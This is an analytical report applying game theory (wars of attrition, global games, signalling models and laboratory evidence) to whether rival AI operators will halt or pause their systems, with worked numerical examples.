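Let h be the rate at which the rival stops. An operator that waits a little longer expects to lose λD per unit of time from disaster and to gain hv from the rival's stopping. The two are equal when

h = λD/v.

Both sides stop at this rate, so the chance that disaster comes before either stops is

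λ/(λ + 2λD/v) = 1/(1 + 2D/v).

In the first section's illustration, the winner gained 1 and the loser lost 1, so v is 2. If D is 9, the chance of disaster is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, whatever the disaster rate is.

| Disaster rate per month | Rate at which each side stops | Average length of the contest | Chance that disaster comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 18% | 2.5 months | 10% |
| 2% | 9% | 5 months | 10% |
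| 0.5% | 2.25% | 20 months | 10% |

If the systems are eight times safer, the contest lasts eight times longer, so the total risk is unchanged. Safety improvements had a similar effect in chicken, where they gave each operator less reason to halt.

On average, the contest also leaves each operator no better off than if it had stopped first on the first day. Its 45 percent chance of outlasting the other adds 0.9 to its expected payoff, but the 10 percent chance of disaster subtracts 0.9.

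Halving the ground lost by the side that stops first reduces v to 1 and the chance of disaster to about 5 percent. Emergency preparations that halve D instead raise the chance of disaster to 18 percent, much as such preparations backfired in chicken.

The operators might also both wait for a repair that will make their systems safe. Suppose reaching the repair together gives each operator a payoff halfway between those for stopping first and stopping second. At a disaster rate of 2 percent a month, waiting is an equilibrium if the repair is due within about five months.

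*The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2019) shows that the random equilibria behind these figures disappear if the payoffs fluctuate during the contest and the two sides would get different amounts by leaving. However small the fluctuations and the difference are, only equilibria without randomization remain. The 10 percent figure is therefore a better guide to two closely matched operators than to a pair in which one is plainly more likely to give way.

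### Why both firms stop when each can see the other

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a similar problem for two firms developing a dangerous technology. They begin with a discussion at Davos in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get.

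Both firms in the model advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is irreversible. As in the model of pacing, each firm's progress reduces the other's profit, and only the more advanced firm creates danger. Here the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends when that firm stops advancing. Once both firms have stopped, they keep earning, without risk, from what they have built.

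Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier, the technology of the more advanced firm, ends up between two bounds. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper bound is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it wrongly believed the rival was about to stop.

One of their examples has a disaster rate that starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. For a firm level with its rival, progress raises profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from a better product and 0.5 from taking market share. The upper bound is the point at which the danger catches up with this gain:

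0.2e^(0.4t) = 0.8, which gives t = 3.5.

The lower bound is 1.9, because a firm with no real competitor has less market share left to win. If market share did not depend on who was ahead, both bounds would be 1.0.

Backward reasoning explains why neither firm goes past the upper bound. Suppose one firm has stopped and the other reaches the bound alone. The danger from any further progress would outweigh the added profit, so it stops as well. Now suppose both are still active at the bound. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too, which leaves them level and safe. A firm that continued would at best get ahead of a rival that had stopped, and that is no longer worth the risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms, since each one that stops can expect the rest to follow.

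The same reasoning does not get the firms to stop together below the upper bound. If both planned to stop at 2.0, for instance, each would do better to continue for a while after the other stopped. They therefore either stop together at the bound or stop at different times below it. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for this example, both continue to the bound.

An upper bound on the race offers little reassurance if it is so high that disaster is likely before the firms reach it. By the time the frontier reaches 3.5, the accumulated chance of disaster is 78 percent, compared with 22 percent at 1.0. Halving the danger at every level of technology moves the upper bound to 5.2 and raises the chance of disaster before that point to 83 percent. As in the war of attrition, the firms offset the extra safety by advancing the technology further.

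### When a firm learns late that its rival has stopped

In practice, a firm may not learn straight away that its rival has stopped. OpenAI announced its two-week training pause in August 2026 only after it had ended, so no rival could have stopped in response. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a random delay before the rival learns of a stop. During the delay, the firm that has stopped falls behind while the danger continues.

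Their example of this starts at a point where each firm would want to stop if it knew that the other had. Disaster arrives at a rate of 1 per unit of time, and firms discount the future at 0.1. Measured in units of current profit, the possible results for a firm are:

- 10 if both stop immediately;
- 1.18 if both race until disaster strikes;
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

A firm that stops first risks losing 0.44 for a chance to gain up to 8.82. But if the news travels slowly enough, disaster will probably strike before the rival responds. Racing for ever then becomes an equilibrium, although the firms could still stop together. For this to happen with these numbers, the average delay must exceed 15 units of time, which is 15 times the expected time before a race ends in disaster. Slow news is therefore a fairly minor obstacle in this example, provided each firm knows that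 its rival is rational.

When news travels faster than that, the firms always stop eventually, but each wants confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself. This is a war of attrition in which the prize for stopping second is whatever a firm can gain before it learns of its rival's stop. A shorter delay reduces the prize, but the harm to both firms from each moment of joint racing does not change. They therefore stop sooner, and the average distance by which they overshoot the upper bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

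In the earlier illustration, this would mean a lower v. If monitoring cut v from 2 to 0.2, the chance of disaster would drop from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

### A rival that may never stop

The backward reasoning fails if a firm doubts that its rival will respond. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. They call this type "crazy", but a government that would rather risk disaster than lose would behave the same way. A rational firm gains nothing by stopping if its rival is this type, because the disaster will come anyway and the firm might as well earn what it can until then.

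*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) contains an earlier version of the idea, in which either of two firms may have costs so low that it never leaves the market. That possibility helps the theorist by leaving the game with a single equilibrium, but in *Racing to Ruin* it can make disaster certain.

Let trust be the probability that the rival is rational. Keep the numbers of the last example, and suppose that a firm takes 3.3 units of time on average to notice that its rival has stopped. There are then three zones:

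- If trust is below 7 percent, neither firm ever stops.
- Between 7 and 26 percent, rational firms may both stop immediately, but they may also race for ever.
- Above 26 percent, a firm would rather stop first than race for ever, so an endless race between rational firms is no longer certain in any equilibrium. It becomes less likely as trust grows.

These thresholds are low because the danger is extreme. If disaster arrived at a rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the thresholds would rise to 37 and 54 percent. A milder danger requires more trust, as in the simpler assurance games, because a firm that keeps racing has less to lose.

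Better monitoring can make things worse at first. Two firms that plan to stop at the same moment are each tempted to keep going until they see that the other has stopped. Waiting is dangerous if confirmation takes a long time, so a firm does better to stop as planned. When confirmation comes quickly, waiting carries little risk, and the firms need more trust to stop as planned. But quick detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. The next table shows both effects when trust is 8.3 percent.

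| Average delay in noticing a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result when trust is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 7.3% | 25.9% | both may stop at once, or race for ever |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | both race for ever |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% | a certain endless race is ruled out |

When the delay shrinks from 3.3 to 1, the firms can no longer stop together, and neither is yet willing to stop first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if the delay shrinks further. Even then the improvement may be slight, because Fudenberg and Koh can guarantee only that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is at most 90 percent. If each firm thought there was an even chance that the other was rational, this limit would fall below 1 percent.

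Even perfect monitoring would not help two firms whose trust in each other was below 4.7 percent. An inspector can report whether a rival has stopped, but if the rival is still running, the report is no evidence of what it will do next. A government setting up monitoring between two deeply suspicious rivals should expect little from a modest improvement in monitoring, and may do better to arrange for one of them to stop first. The effect depends on trust falling within a narrow range, though, and better monitoring would not harm rivals with more confidence in each other.

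### Which side yields

So far the two sides have been identical. If they differ, the side with less to lose tends to stop sooner in the random equilibrium. This is because each side's stopping rate has to keep its *rival* willing to wait, so it depends on how much the rival would lose in a disaster. Suppose that one operator would lose 9 and the other 4.5, that v is 2 for both, and that the disaster rate is 2 percent a month. The operator with more to lose stops at a rate of 4.5 percent a month and the other at 9 percent. This is hard to believe, which is another reason to doubt the random equilibrium when the sides are visibly unequal.

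Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985), in *Exit*, make a clearer prediction about firms in a declining industry. If the firms have the same unit costs but different market shares, the largest firm leaves first in the only equilibrium where every threat is credible. As demand shrinks, a large firm becomes unprofitable even as a monopolist, while a small one could still survive alone. Both can work out that the large firm will have to leave eventually, so the small firm has a reason to wait.

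A deadline has the same effect on halting. Suppose that D is 9, v is 2 and the disaster rate is 2 percent a month, and that both sides know one operator will have to stop after three years, perhaps because its money will run out. Its rival has no deadline and is willing to wait up to about ten months for a certain victory. Once ten months remain, the first operator knows that it cannot win, so it stops. But this means the rival only has to wait until that point, so it is willing to start waiting ten months earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present, so the operator with the deadline stops immediately, before any danger has built up.

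It is less obvious whether the leader or the laggard in AI resembles the large firm. If more capable systems are more dangerous, the leader's system will be the first to become too risky to run even if it had no rival, so the leader should yield. But the leader may earn far more from its system, which would let it hold out longer. Ghemawat and Nalebuff find that a large firm can outlast a small one if its costs are low enough, though their numerical examples suggest the cost advantage may have to be surprisingly large.

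The evidence from industry is mixed. In *Exit from Declining Industries*, Lieberman (1990) examined 30 chemical products and found that, contrary to the prediction, most of the firms that left were small. Small plants also closed more often, but among plants of the same size, those owned by large firms with several plants were more likely to close.

That last result fits *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990), in which firms can cut their capacity gradually. Large firms then shrink first, until they are as small as their rivals. An AI leader might similarly restrict its system to what the laggard can offer, which would be easier to accept than switching it off. This may be the more relevant prediction for operators that can limit a system's uses or withdraw its riskiest functions one at a time.

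Operators may not know which of them is weaker. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's, and the longer the rival stays, the more each suspects that the rival can afford to stay. This uncertainty can cause delay even when the sides are unequal, because the weaker one does not know at the start that it will lose. An operator also gains by appearing stronger than it is, for example by making the commitments that help in chicken.

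Adding competitors does not always prolong the contest. Klemperer and Bulow (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, consider a market with room for only some of its firms. If a firm's losses end when it leaves, the weakest firms leave at once, until there is only one more firm than the market has room for. With five AI laboratories and room for one, three would stop immediately and the remaining two would each wait for the other to stop. Private harm fits this case, because a laboratory escapes it by halting.

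But if every firm, including those that have given up, keeps incurring losses until the contest is settled, each firm's exit time depends neither on the number of excess competitors nor on what the others do. A shared risk from AI is closer to this case, because a laboratory that stops is still exposed to the systems of those that have not, and so has less reason to stop quickly. The comparison is imperfect, since each laboratory that stops may reduce the danger for everyone.

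### From stopping development to switching off

The results so far from *Racing to Ruin* depend on the danger ending when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider state risk, which stopping development does not reduce. This is closer to the problem of a system already in use. Only the additional danger from the next step gives a firm a reason to stop, so a constant danger does not slow the race, even if it is severe.

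In this version, a higher level of danger can prolong the race. Suppose firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1, and further progress raises profits at a rate of 0.3 and the disaster rate by 0.1 per unit of progress. The loss from continuing is the increase in the disaster rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current disaster rate. If the current disaster rate is 0.1, the loss is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 gain, so the firm stops. If it is 0.4, the loss is only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. Switching the systems off would remove the persistent danger, but firms in their model do not have that choice.

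The simple war of attrition is easier to apply to a halt. In that model, the danger ends when the first side stops, but in practice a rival's system may still cause a disaster after the operator has switched its own off. If the disaster would also destroy the rival's gains, this remaining risk does not change how fast each side stops, because it reduces the gain from stopping second and the benefit of stopping first by the same proportion. In the example, the contest still has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster. If the remaining system then has a 20 percent chance of causing one, the total risk rises to 28 percent.

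Income from a system in use, by contrast, changes how fast each side stops. If an operator earns y a month by running, the net cost of waiting falls to λD − y and each side stops at the rate (λD − y)/v. The disaster rate then no longer cancels out of the chance of disaster before either side stops. If D is 9, v is 2 and y is 0.09, that chance is 18 percent at a disaster rate of 2 percent a month. At 1 percent a month, the income covers the expected loss, so neither side has a reason to stop and both systems run until the disaster happens.

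## Acting on private warnings: global games

Most of the models so far assume that both operators know how dangerous their systems are. In practice, each operator would learn about the danger from its own tests and accidents, and would have to decide whether to halt without knowing what its rival had found. Economists study such decisions as *global games*, in which the payoffs depend on an unknown quantity and each player gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of it. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that, with two players and two actions, small errors in these readings can leave only one reasonable outcome in a game that would otherwise have several equilibria.

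No one seems to have published a global-games model of AI rivalry yet. In the nearest models, by Fudenberg and Koh and by Roussel and colleagues, both sides have the same view of the danger. But we can apply the method to the illustration in the first section.

### A cutoff for two operators

Let V = 1 and D = 9 again, and suppose that two running systems are 1.2 times as dangerous as one (p2 = 1.2 × p1), because most of their dangers overlap. If both operators know p1 exactly, running is dominant when p1 is below 10 percent and halting is dominant when it is above about 36 percent. Between these values, the operators face an assurance game with two equilibria, one in which both halt and one in which both run.

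Now suppose that each operator gets its own reading of p1, with a typical error of one percentage point, and that before the readings every level of danger seemed equally likely. An operator that reads 36 percent or more halts whatever it expects its rival to do. One that reads 35 percent sees about a 30 percent chance that its rival has read more than 36 percent and will halt. At that level of danger its critical belief is below 1 percent, so it halts too. The same argument covers every reading down to about 33 percent. Once an operator knows that its rival will halt at any reading of 33 percent or more, it should halt at 31 percent or more, and the same reasoning then lowers the threshold to 29 percent and then to 27.

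A similar chain of reasoning starts from low readings. An operator runs if its reading is below 10 percent. With a slightly higher reading, it would halt only if it were almost certain that its rival would too, but the rival may well have read less than 10 percent. It therefore runs at readings up to 11.3 percent, and repeating the argument raises that limit to 12.2 and then 12.8 percent.

The two chains meet at 15.3 percent. If the errors become very small, the meeting point moves to 15.6 percent, where the critical belief is exactly one half. An operator whose reading is right at the cutoff thinks its rival is equally likely to have read more or less, however accurate the readings are. It therefore gives the rival even odds of halting, and at even odds halting is better when R + S exceeds T + P. With these payoffs, that means

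p1 > 2V/(2V + 1.2D) = 2/12.8, or 15.6 percent.

| Risk from one system | Payoff if both halt | Payoff if both run | Critical belief | Result with very accurate private readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0 | −0.86 | none (running is dominant) | both run |
| 12% | 0 | −1.30 | 77% | both run |
| 15% | 0 | −1.62 | 54% | both run |
| 20% | 0 | −2.16 | 31% | both halt |
| 40% | 0 | −4.32 | none (halting is dominant) | both halt |

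At a risk of 12 percent, both operators have seen the danger, each knows that the other has seen it, and both would gain from a joint halt. Both keep running because they lack *common knowledge*, which requires each to know that the other knows, and so on without end. Suppose no reading is wrong by more than half a percentage point. An operator that reads 12 percent knows that its rival has read at least 11. But a rival that had read 11 would think the first operator might have read 10, and an operator that had read 10 would think its rival might have read 9, at which point the rival would certainly run. If the errors were smaller, the chain would take more steps but would still reach a reading at which an operator would certainly run.

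No board of directors reasons like this, but Morris and Shin (2000) argue in their survey, *Global Games*, that it doesn't have to. A player who treats the others' behaviour as unknown, and so assumes that a single rival is equally likely to halt or continue, makes the same choice. The 15.6 percent cutoff therefore describes cautious operators that have no view of each other. Two operators that have halted together before might do better.

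The cutoff is higher for switching off a system than for pausing development. If users would lose 0.25 when a system goes off (the dependence cost H), a mutual halt is an equilibrium only above 12.5 percent, and the cutoff with private readings rises from 15.6 to 19.5 percent. But an operator that halts alone can switch its system back on. If it could do so fast enough to lose only half the prize, and H were zero, the cutoff would fall to 8.5 percent.

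### Public warnings

If the operators tell each other their readings, each has a reason to exaggerate the danger, because it is better off if its rival halts, whether or not it halts too. Neither therefore has much reason to believe the other. A warning from a body that both trust, such as a government testing institute, avoids this problem.

Each operator also learns from a public warning what its rival has heard. Morris and Shin use this to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when a central banker says something obvious. Traders who care how others will respond have good reason to give public news extra weight.

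Suppose an institute publishes an estimate of p1 with a typical error of four percentage points, and each operator combines it with its own more accurate reading. If the institute says 20 percent, an operator halts when its combined estimate is above 13.6 percent. If the institute says 12 percent, the operator halts only above 17.1 percent. An operator with a combined estimate of 15 percent therefore halts after the first announcement and runs after the second, because it expects its rival to behave differently even though its own estimate of the danger is the same.

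More precise public information can bring back multiple equilibria. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, note that there is a single equilibrium only if private information is precise enough compared with public information. Suppose the institute reports a risk of 20 percent, with a typical error of two points. The operators might both halt at any combined estimate above about 10 percent, or both keep running until it reaches about 35 percent. Such a warning makes a joint halt possible at risks where private readings would have ruled it out, but it also makes a joint run possible at 20 percent, where private readings alone would have led both to halt. An institute that publishes a precise figure may therefore need to say what it expects both operators to do about it.

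### Laboratory tests

In a working paper, Heinemann and colleagues report testing the theory on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in groups of 15. Each student chose between A, which paid a fixed amount, and B, which paid Y if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. Y varied between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people had to choose B for it to pay. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in 12 each student saw a private reading within 10 points of it. Choosing B is like halting, since both turn out well if enough others join in and badly if they don't.

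About 92 percent of first-time participants' strategies were consistent with a sensible cutoff, above which they chose B. The best cutoff for the whole group would have been equal to the fixed payment. The next table compares the prediction for private readings with the cutoffs at which groups succeeded.

| Fixed payment for A | People needed for B when Y is 50 | Predicted cutoff | Observed, private readings | Observed, public information |
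|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 8 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 8 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

The theory correctly predicts the direction of the changes. Its predictions are fairly accurate when the fixed payment is 20, but when the payment was 50, students took the risk of cooperating much sooner than predicted. With public information, the cutoff was about 2.5 points lower on average, and results were no harder to predict. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), also finds only small differences between public and private information. These results give little support to the fear that a public warning would set off a joint run.

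Past success also seems to have helped. Groups that started with the payment of 50, where they coordinated close to the best cutoff, later used a cutoff about 5 points lower at the payment of 20 than groups that started with 20. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that these students had learned to trust the group.

Two operators are more like the pairs that Szkup and Trevino studied in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*. In their experiment, 202 students at New York University each played 50 rounds with the same partner. In each round, a student could choose a safe action that paid nothing, or pay 18 to take a risky action that usually succeeded only if the partner took it too. The reward for success varied from round to round. Pairs would do best by taking the risky action whenever the reward was above 18, while the risk-dominant cutoff was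 36.

| Typical error in the private reading | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| none | several equilibria | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |

About 93 percent of those with private readings used a cutoff, but the cutoffs moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. Students with accurate readings cooperated more readily than the theory predicts, and those with inaccurate readings cooperated less. Szkup and Trevino asked other students what they expected their partners to do, and those with accurate readings were too optimistic while those with inaccurate readings were too pessimistic. Being unsure of the facts seems to make people less confident that others will cooperate.

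If operators behave the same way, better danger tests would encourage mutual halts even when each side keeps its results private. However, Heinemann and colleagues cite an earlier two-player test by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter in which subjects settled on the risk-dominant choice with both kinds of information. Operators could well be more cautious than students, too, because an operator that halts alone might lose its business, while a student who misjudges a partner loses a few dollars.

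### Private doubts about the rival's motives

An operator may know how dangerous the systems are but not how badly its rival wants to win. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model this kind of uncertainty in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. Two states decide whether to build new weapons, each knowing only its own cost of building. A state suffers a large loss if only its rival builds, and makes a small gain if it builds alone. Nearly every possible type of state would prefer that neither build, but a state whose cost is below the small gain will build whatever its rival does.

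For example, let the loss be 1 and the gain 0.01, and let every cost between 0 and 0.9 be equally likely. Then 1.1 percent of states would build regardless of what they expect the rival to do. Because the rival might be one of these, a state with a cost of up to 0.021 also prefers to build, which raises the proportion to 2.3 percent. States with slightly higher costs then prefer to build too, and the proportion rises to 3.7 percent, then 5.2. After about two dozen steps, every state builds. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, a small chance of aggression did not grow like this, because each country knew how likely the other was to attack.

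The chain stops if states with low costs are rare enough. It can also stop if one side's cost is public. In the example, the two states can then avoid the arms race about 97 percent of the time. An operator that let outsiders see how much it stood to gain by keeping its AI running might therefore calm its rival without learning anything in return.

Talking can help too, even though each side would like to appear peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium in which each state first says whether it is a "dove" or a "hawk". Ordinary states and the most aggressive ones say "dove", while moderately tough ones say "hawk". If both say "dove", they hold back unless one of them was lying. If both say "hawk", they also hold back, but if their answers differ, both build weapons. The moderately tough states accept a higher chance of an arms race because they care most about knowing what the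 other side will do. If the most aggressive states are rare enough, talking reduces the chance of an arms race from 100% to nearly zero. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk cannot solve the problem when the cause is an unreliable warning system that might trigger an attack by mistake.

### Raising the payoff for halting alone

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) applies global games to two armed groups that repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. It distinguishes a *predatory* motive, the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, from a *preemptive* one, the gain from attacking an opponent that is about to attack. If both groups know the benefits of peace exactly, only the predatory motive determines whether peace can last. If each group has its own private reading of those benefits, both motives matter, even when the readings are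 almost perfect. In this report's notation, peace between equals requires R − T to exceed P − S, which is the even-odds rule.

This changes the effect of weapons. More destructive weapons reduce an attacker's gains (T) but also make a surprise attack worse for its victim (S). Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that moderately destructive weapons may therefore make war more likely, while extremely destructive ones usually deter it. They suggest this is one reason nuclear weapons may have kept the peace while semi-automatic rifles fuelled civil wars. Threats of sabotage between AI rivals could have the same two effects if an operator that halts also loses the means to defend itself.

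When both groups have perfect information, peacekeepers who arrive late make war more likely by making it less damaging. When the groups have private readings instead, the same peacekeepers may prevent war by reducing the fear of being the victim. An operator that halts alone could receive similar protection. In the halting example, at a risk of 12 percent, R − T is 0.20 and P − S is 0.66. If a government promised to compensate a lone halter with slightly more than the difference, 0.46, both operators would halt, and the government would almost never have to pay. The same promise would seem pointless in a model with perfect information, where a mutual halt is already an equilibrium.

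A halt between two unequal operators can survive small private doubts only if their critical beliefs add up to less than 100 percent. In the earlier example based on the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader needed 56 percent trust and the laggard 92 percent if a halt preserved the lead, and 71 and 48 percent if it removed the lead. These add up to 148 and 119 percent, so small private doubts would stop either halt. Inequality can still help. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that a much stronger group has little to fear and a much weaker one gains little by striking first, so peace may survive between them when equals would fight. The weaker group must keep enough weapons to deter the stronger one.

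### Why the method fails in chicken

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extend the single-outcome result to any number of players and actions. They assume that a player becomes more inclined to do something when others do it, which doesn't hold in chicken, where a player becomes less inclined.

Suppose that two running systems are six times as dangerous as one. Running is then dominant when p1 is below about 2 percent, halting is dominant above 10 percent, and the game is chicken in between. An operator that reads slightly less than 10 percent knows that its rival may have read more than 10 percent, in which case the rival will halt. In an assurance game, the rival's possible halt would be a reason to halt too, but in chicken it is a reason to keep running, so the chain of reasoning stops at its first step.

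A shared cutoff doesn't work either. Suppose the rival halts at readings above 4 percent. An operator with a reading of 6 percent expects the rival to halt and would rather run, while one with a reading of 3 percent expects the rival to run and would rather halt. Heinemann and colleagues mention a similar reversal in experiments where players decide whether to enter a market with limited room. Two outcomes remain in the halting example, and they differ in which operator halts from about 2 percent and which halts only from 10. Private warnings do not determine which outcome occurs.

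A clear difference between the operators can determine which one halts. If one would lose 15 in a disaster and the other 9, halting becomes dominant for the first at a risk of 6.25 percent, while the second still wants to run if its rival halts. The reasoning starts from this point and, when readings are very accurate, implies that the operator with more to lose halts throughout the range.

A government that plans to issue warnings therefore needs to know whether fear of the rival makes an operator more likely to run its AI or to halt it. Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* that in a dispute between states, expecting aggression makes each side more aggressive if conflict does little damage and striking first is a large advantage. Otherwise, expecting aggression makes each side more likely to back down, as in chicken.

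## Misjudged rivals and signals of reassurance

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state arms because its rival might really be aggressive. Two states can also arm because each has misjudged the other. The psychologist S. Plous argued in the 1980s that the United States and the Soviet Union had made this mistake. It could also lead two operators to keep running AI systems that both would rather switch off.

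### The perceptual dilemma

Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, used survey answers from the United States Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed both countries' political declarations. He concluded that the superpowers were probably not in a prisoner's dilemma, because they saw the payoffs differently and both saw them incorrectly.

He called this situation a *perceptual dilemma*. According to Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, it has three features:

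- each side prefers mutual arms reductions to every other result;
- each wants above all to avoid disarming while the other side arms;
- each believes that the other side would most like to arm alone.

Each side is therefore in an assurance game but thinks that its rival has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first section's assurance game, for example, a disaster lowers each operator's payoff by 9, but each might wrongly believe that it would lower its rival's by only 4, perhaps because the rival's leaders seem reckless.

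| | T | R | P | S | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator's real payoffs | −0.50 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.20 | halt if the rival halts |
| What each thinks its rival's payoffs are | 0.25 | 0 | −0.80 | −1.45 | run whatever the other does |

Each operator expects the other to run, so both run and lose 1.80, although both would have kept an agreement to halt. Watching each other doesn't correct the mistake. Each sees the other run, as it expected, and can't tell whether its rival is aggressive or frightened, because either would run.

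Surveys are an uncertain guide to what a government really wants. A senator has reason to describe his own country as peaceful, and a stand-in for a Soviet official can only guess what Soviet leaders wanted. For his 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of American and Soviet leaders. These legislators had less reason to flatter either side, but they were guessing too. In another Australian survey, of federal parliamentarians, business people, the army and peace groups, respondents saw a prisoner's dilemma more often than a perceptual dilemma.

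Plous accepted in 1993 that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argued that the perceptual dilemma had since become the better model. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that in the early years of the Cold War the United States was initially trusting and wanted security, while the Soviet Union was suspicious and may have wanted to expand. If so, American mistrust was at least partly justified. In Kydd's models, two peaceful states can end up in a spiral of hostility, but a spiral is much more likely to involve a state that really is aggressive.

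Better evidence that people behave differently in the two games comes from a second article by Plous, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987), which compared a strategy of keeping to the status quo with one of offering disarmament initiatives. The status quo strategy kept people competing in both games. The initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, as one would expect if people in the perceptual dilemma already wanted to cooperate. Plous recommended a clear series of disarmament initiatives with a time limit for the superpowers.

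Describing a relationship as a contest can also make people more aggressive. *War or Peace?* found in two experiments that people who saw relations between great powers as competitive were more willing to strike first against citizens of the rival country. They seem to have expected aggression from the other side, and their strikes were mainly defensive, even between Chinese and Japanese participants. Telling two governments that they are in an AI race could therefore help to cause that race.

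### What makes a signal believable

An operator that has misjudged its rival needs evidence that an aggressive rival would be unlikely to produce. A rival is *trustworthy* if it would keep a mutual halt, and *aggressive* if it would run whatever happened. Suppose operator A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that operator B is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy B will halt if A does. A would halt only if it put that chance above 44 percent, its critical belief, so it runs.

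Now B takes some reassuring step. If a trustworthy B would take it 90 percent of the time and an aggressive B 20 percent of the time, Bayes' rule gives A's new belief as

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18/0.34, or 53 percent.

A now halts. If an aggressive B would take the same step 40 percent of the time, A's belief that B is trustworthy rises only to 36 percent, and A still runs. If both types would take it equally often, A learns nothing from it. To raise its belief from 20 percent to above 44 percent, A needs evidence that is at least 3.2 times as likely to come from a trustworthy rival as from an aggressive one. If A starts at 5 percent, the evidence has to be about 15 times as likely.

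Speeches are unlikely to be that informative. *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict* describes an experiment in which people read excerpts from leaders' speeches and judged whether each leader was attacking or defending, with a financial incentive to be accurate. They recognized 69 percent of the defenders but mistook 54 percent of the attackers for defenders. If A is as good a judge as these readers, a speech that sounds defensive is only about 1.3 times as likely to come from a real defender. It would raise A's belief from 20 to 24 percent.

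Kydd argues, in work published in 2000 and 2005, that a signal must be costly to reassure a rival. An aggressive sender must lose more by sending it than it would gain by deceiving the other side, while a trustworthy sender must lose less than it would gain from cooperation. He applies this to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took unilateral steps to disengage from Europe that an expansionist leader would not have taken. These steps eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers that the Soviet Union no longer wanted to expand.

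We can use the payoffs in the table above to calculate how much the signal must reduce B's payoff. Suppose B already knows that A is trustworthy. If an aggressive B persuades A to halt, B runs alone and gets 0.25 instead of −0.80, a gain of 1.05. If a trustworthy B persuades A, both halt and B gets 0 instead of −1.80, a gain of 1.80. A signal that reduces B's payoff by between 1.05 and 1.80 is therefore worth sending only if B is trustworthy.

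| Cost of the signal to B | How often an aggressive B sends it | A's belief if B sends it | How often A then halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | always | 20% | never |
| 0.50 | 31% | 44% | 48% |
| 1.00 | 31% | 44% | 95% |
| 1.05 to 1.80 | never | 100% | always |

If sending the signal lowers B's payoff by 0.50 or 1.00, a trustworthy B always sends it and an aggressive B bluffs just often enough to leave A undecided. The signal is no longer partly credible if the reduction is below about 0.47, because A would then have to halt so rarely that a trustworthy B would not dare to halt either. If the reduction is above 1.80, neither type of B sends the signal.

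In this example, a fully convincing signal costs more than the whole prize, which is worth 1, so few firms would pay for one. The signal has to cost that much because a successful bluff would win the bluffer the prize and also free it from the danger of A's system.

B would lose less by accepting a penalty that applies only if it cheats. Suppose B deposits 0.30 with a third party and loses it if B restarts its system. A trustworthy B loses nothing. An aggressive B would get −0.05 by running alone, so it would also prefer to keep the halt. A no longer needs to know which type B is, but both now depend on the third party to detect a restart and keep the deposit. This is a form of enforcement, and it would also work in a prisoner's dilemma.

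### Building trust with a trial halt

In Kydd's model, the signal is a smaller version of the cooperation that both sides hope for. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes the model as a game with two rounds, in which each side knows its own type but not the other's. Both sides choose whether to cooperate in a first round with limited stakes, see what the other did, and then choose again with the full stakes.

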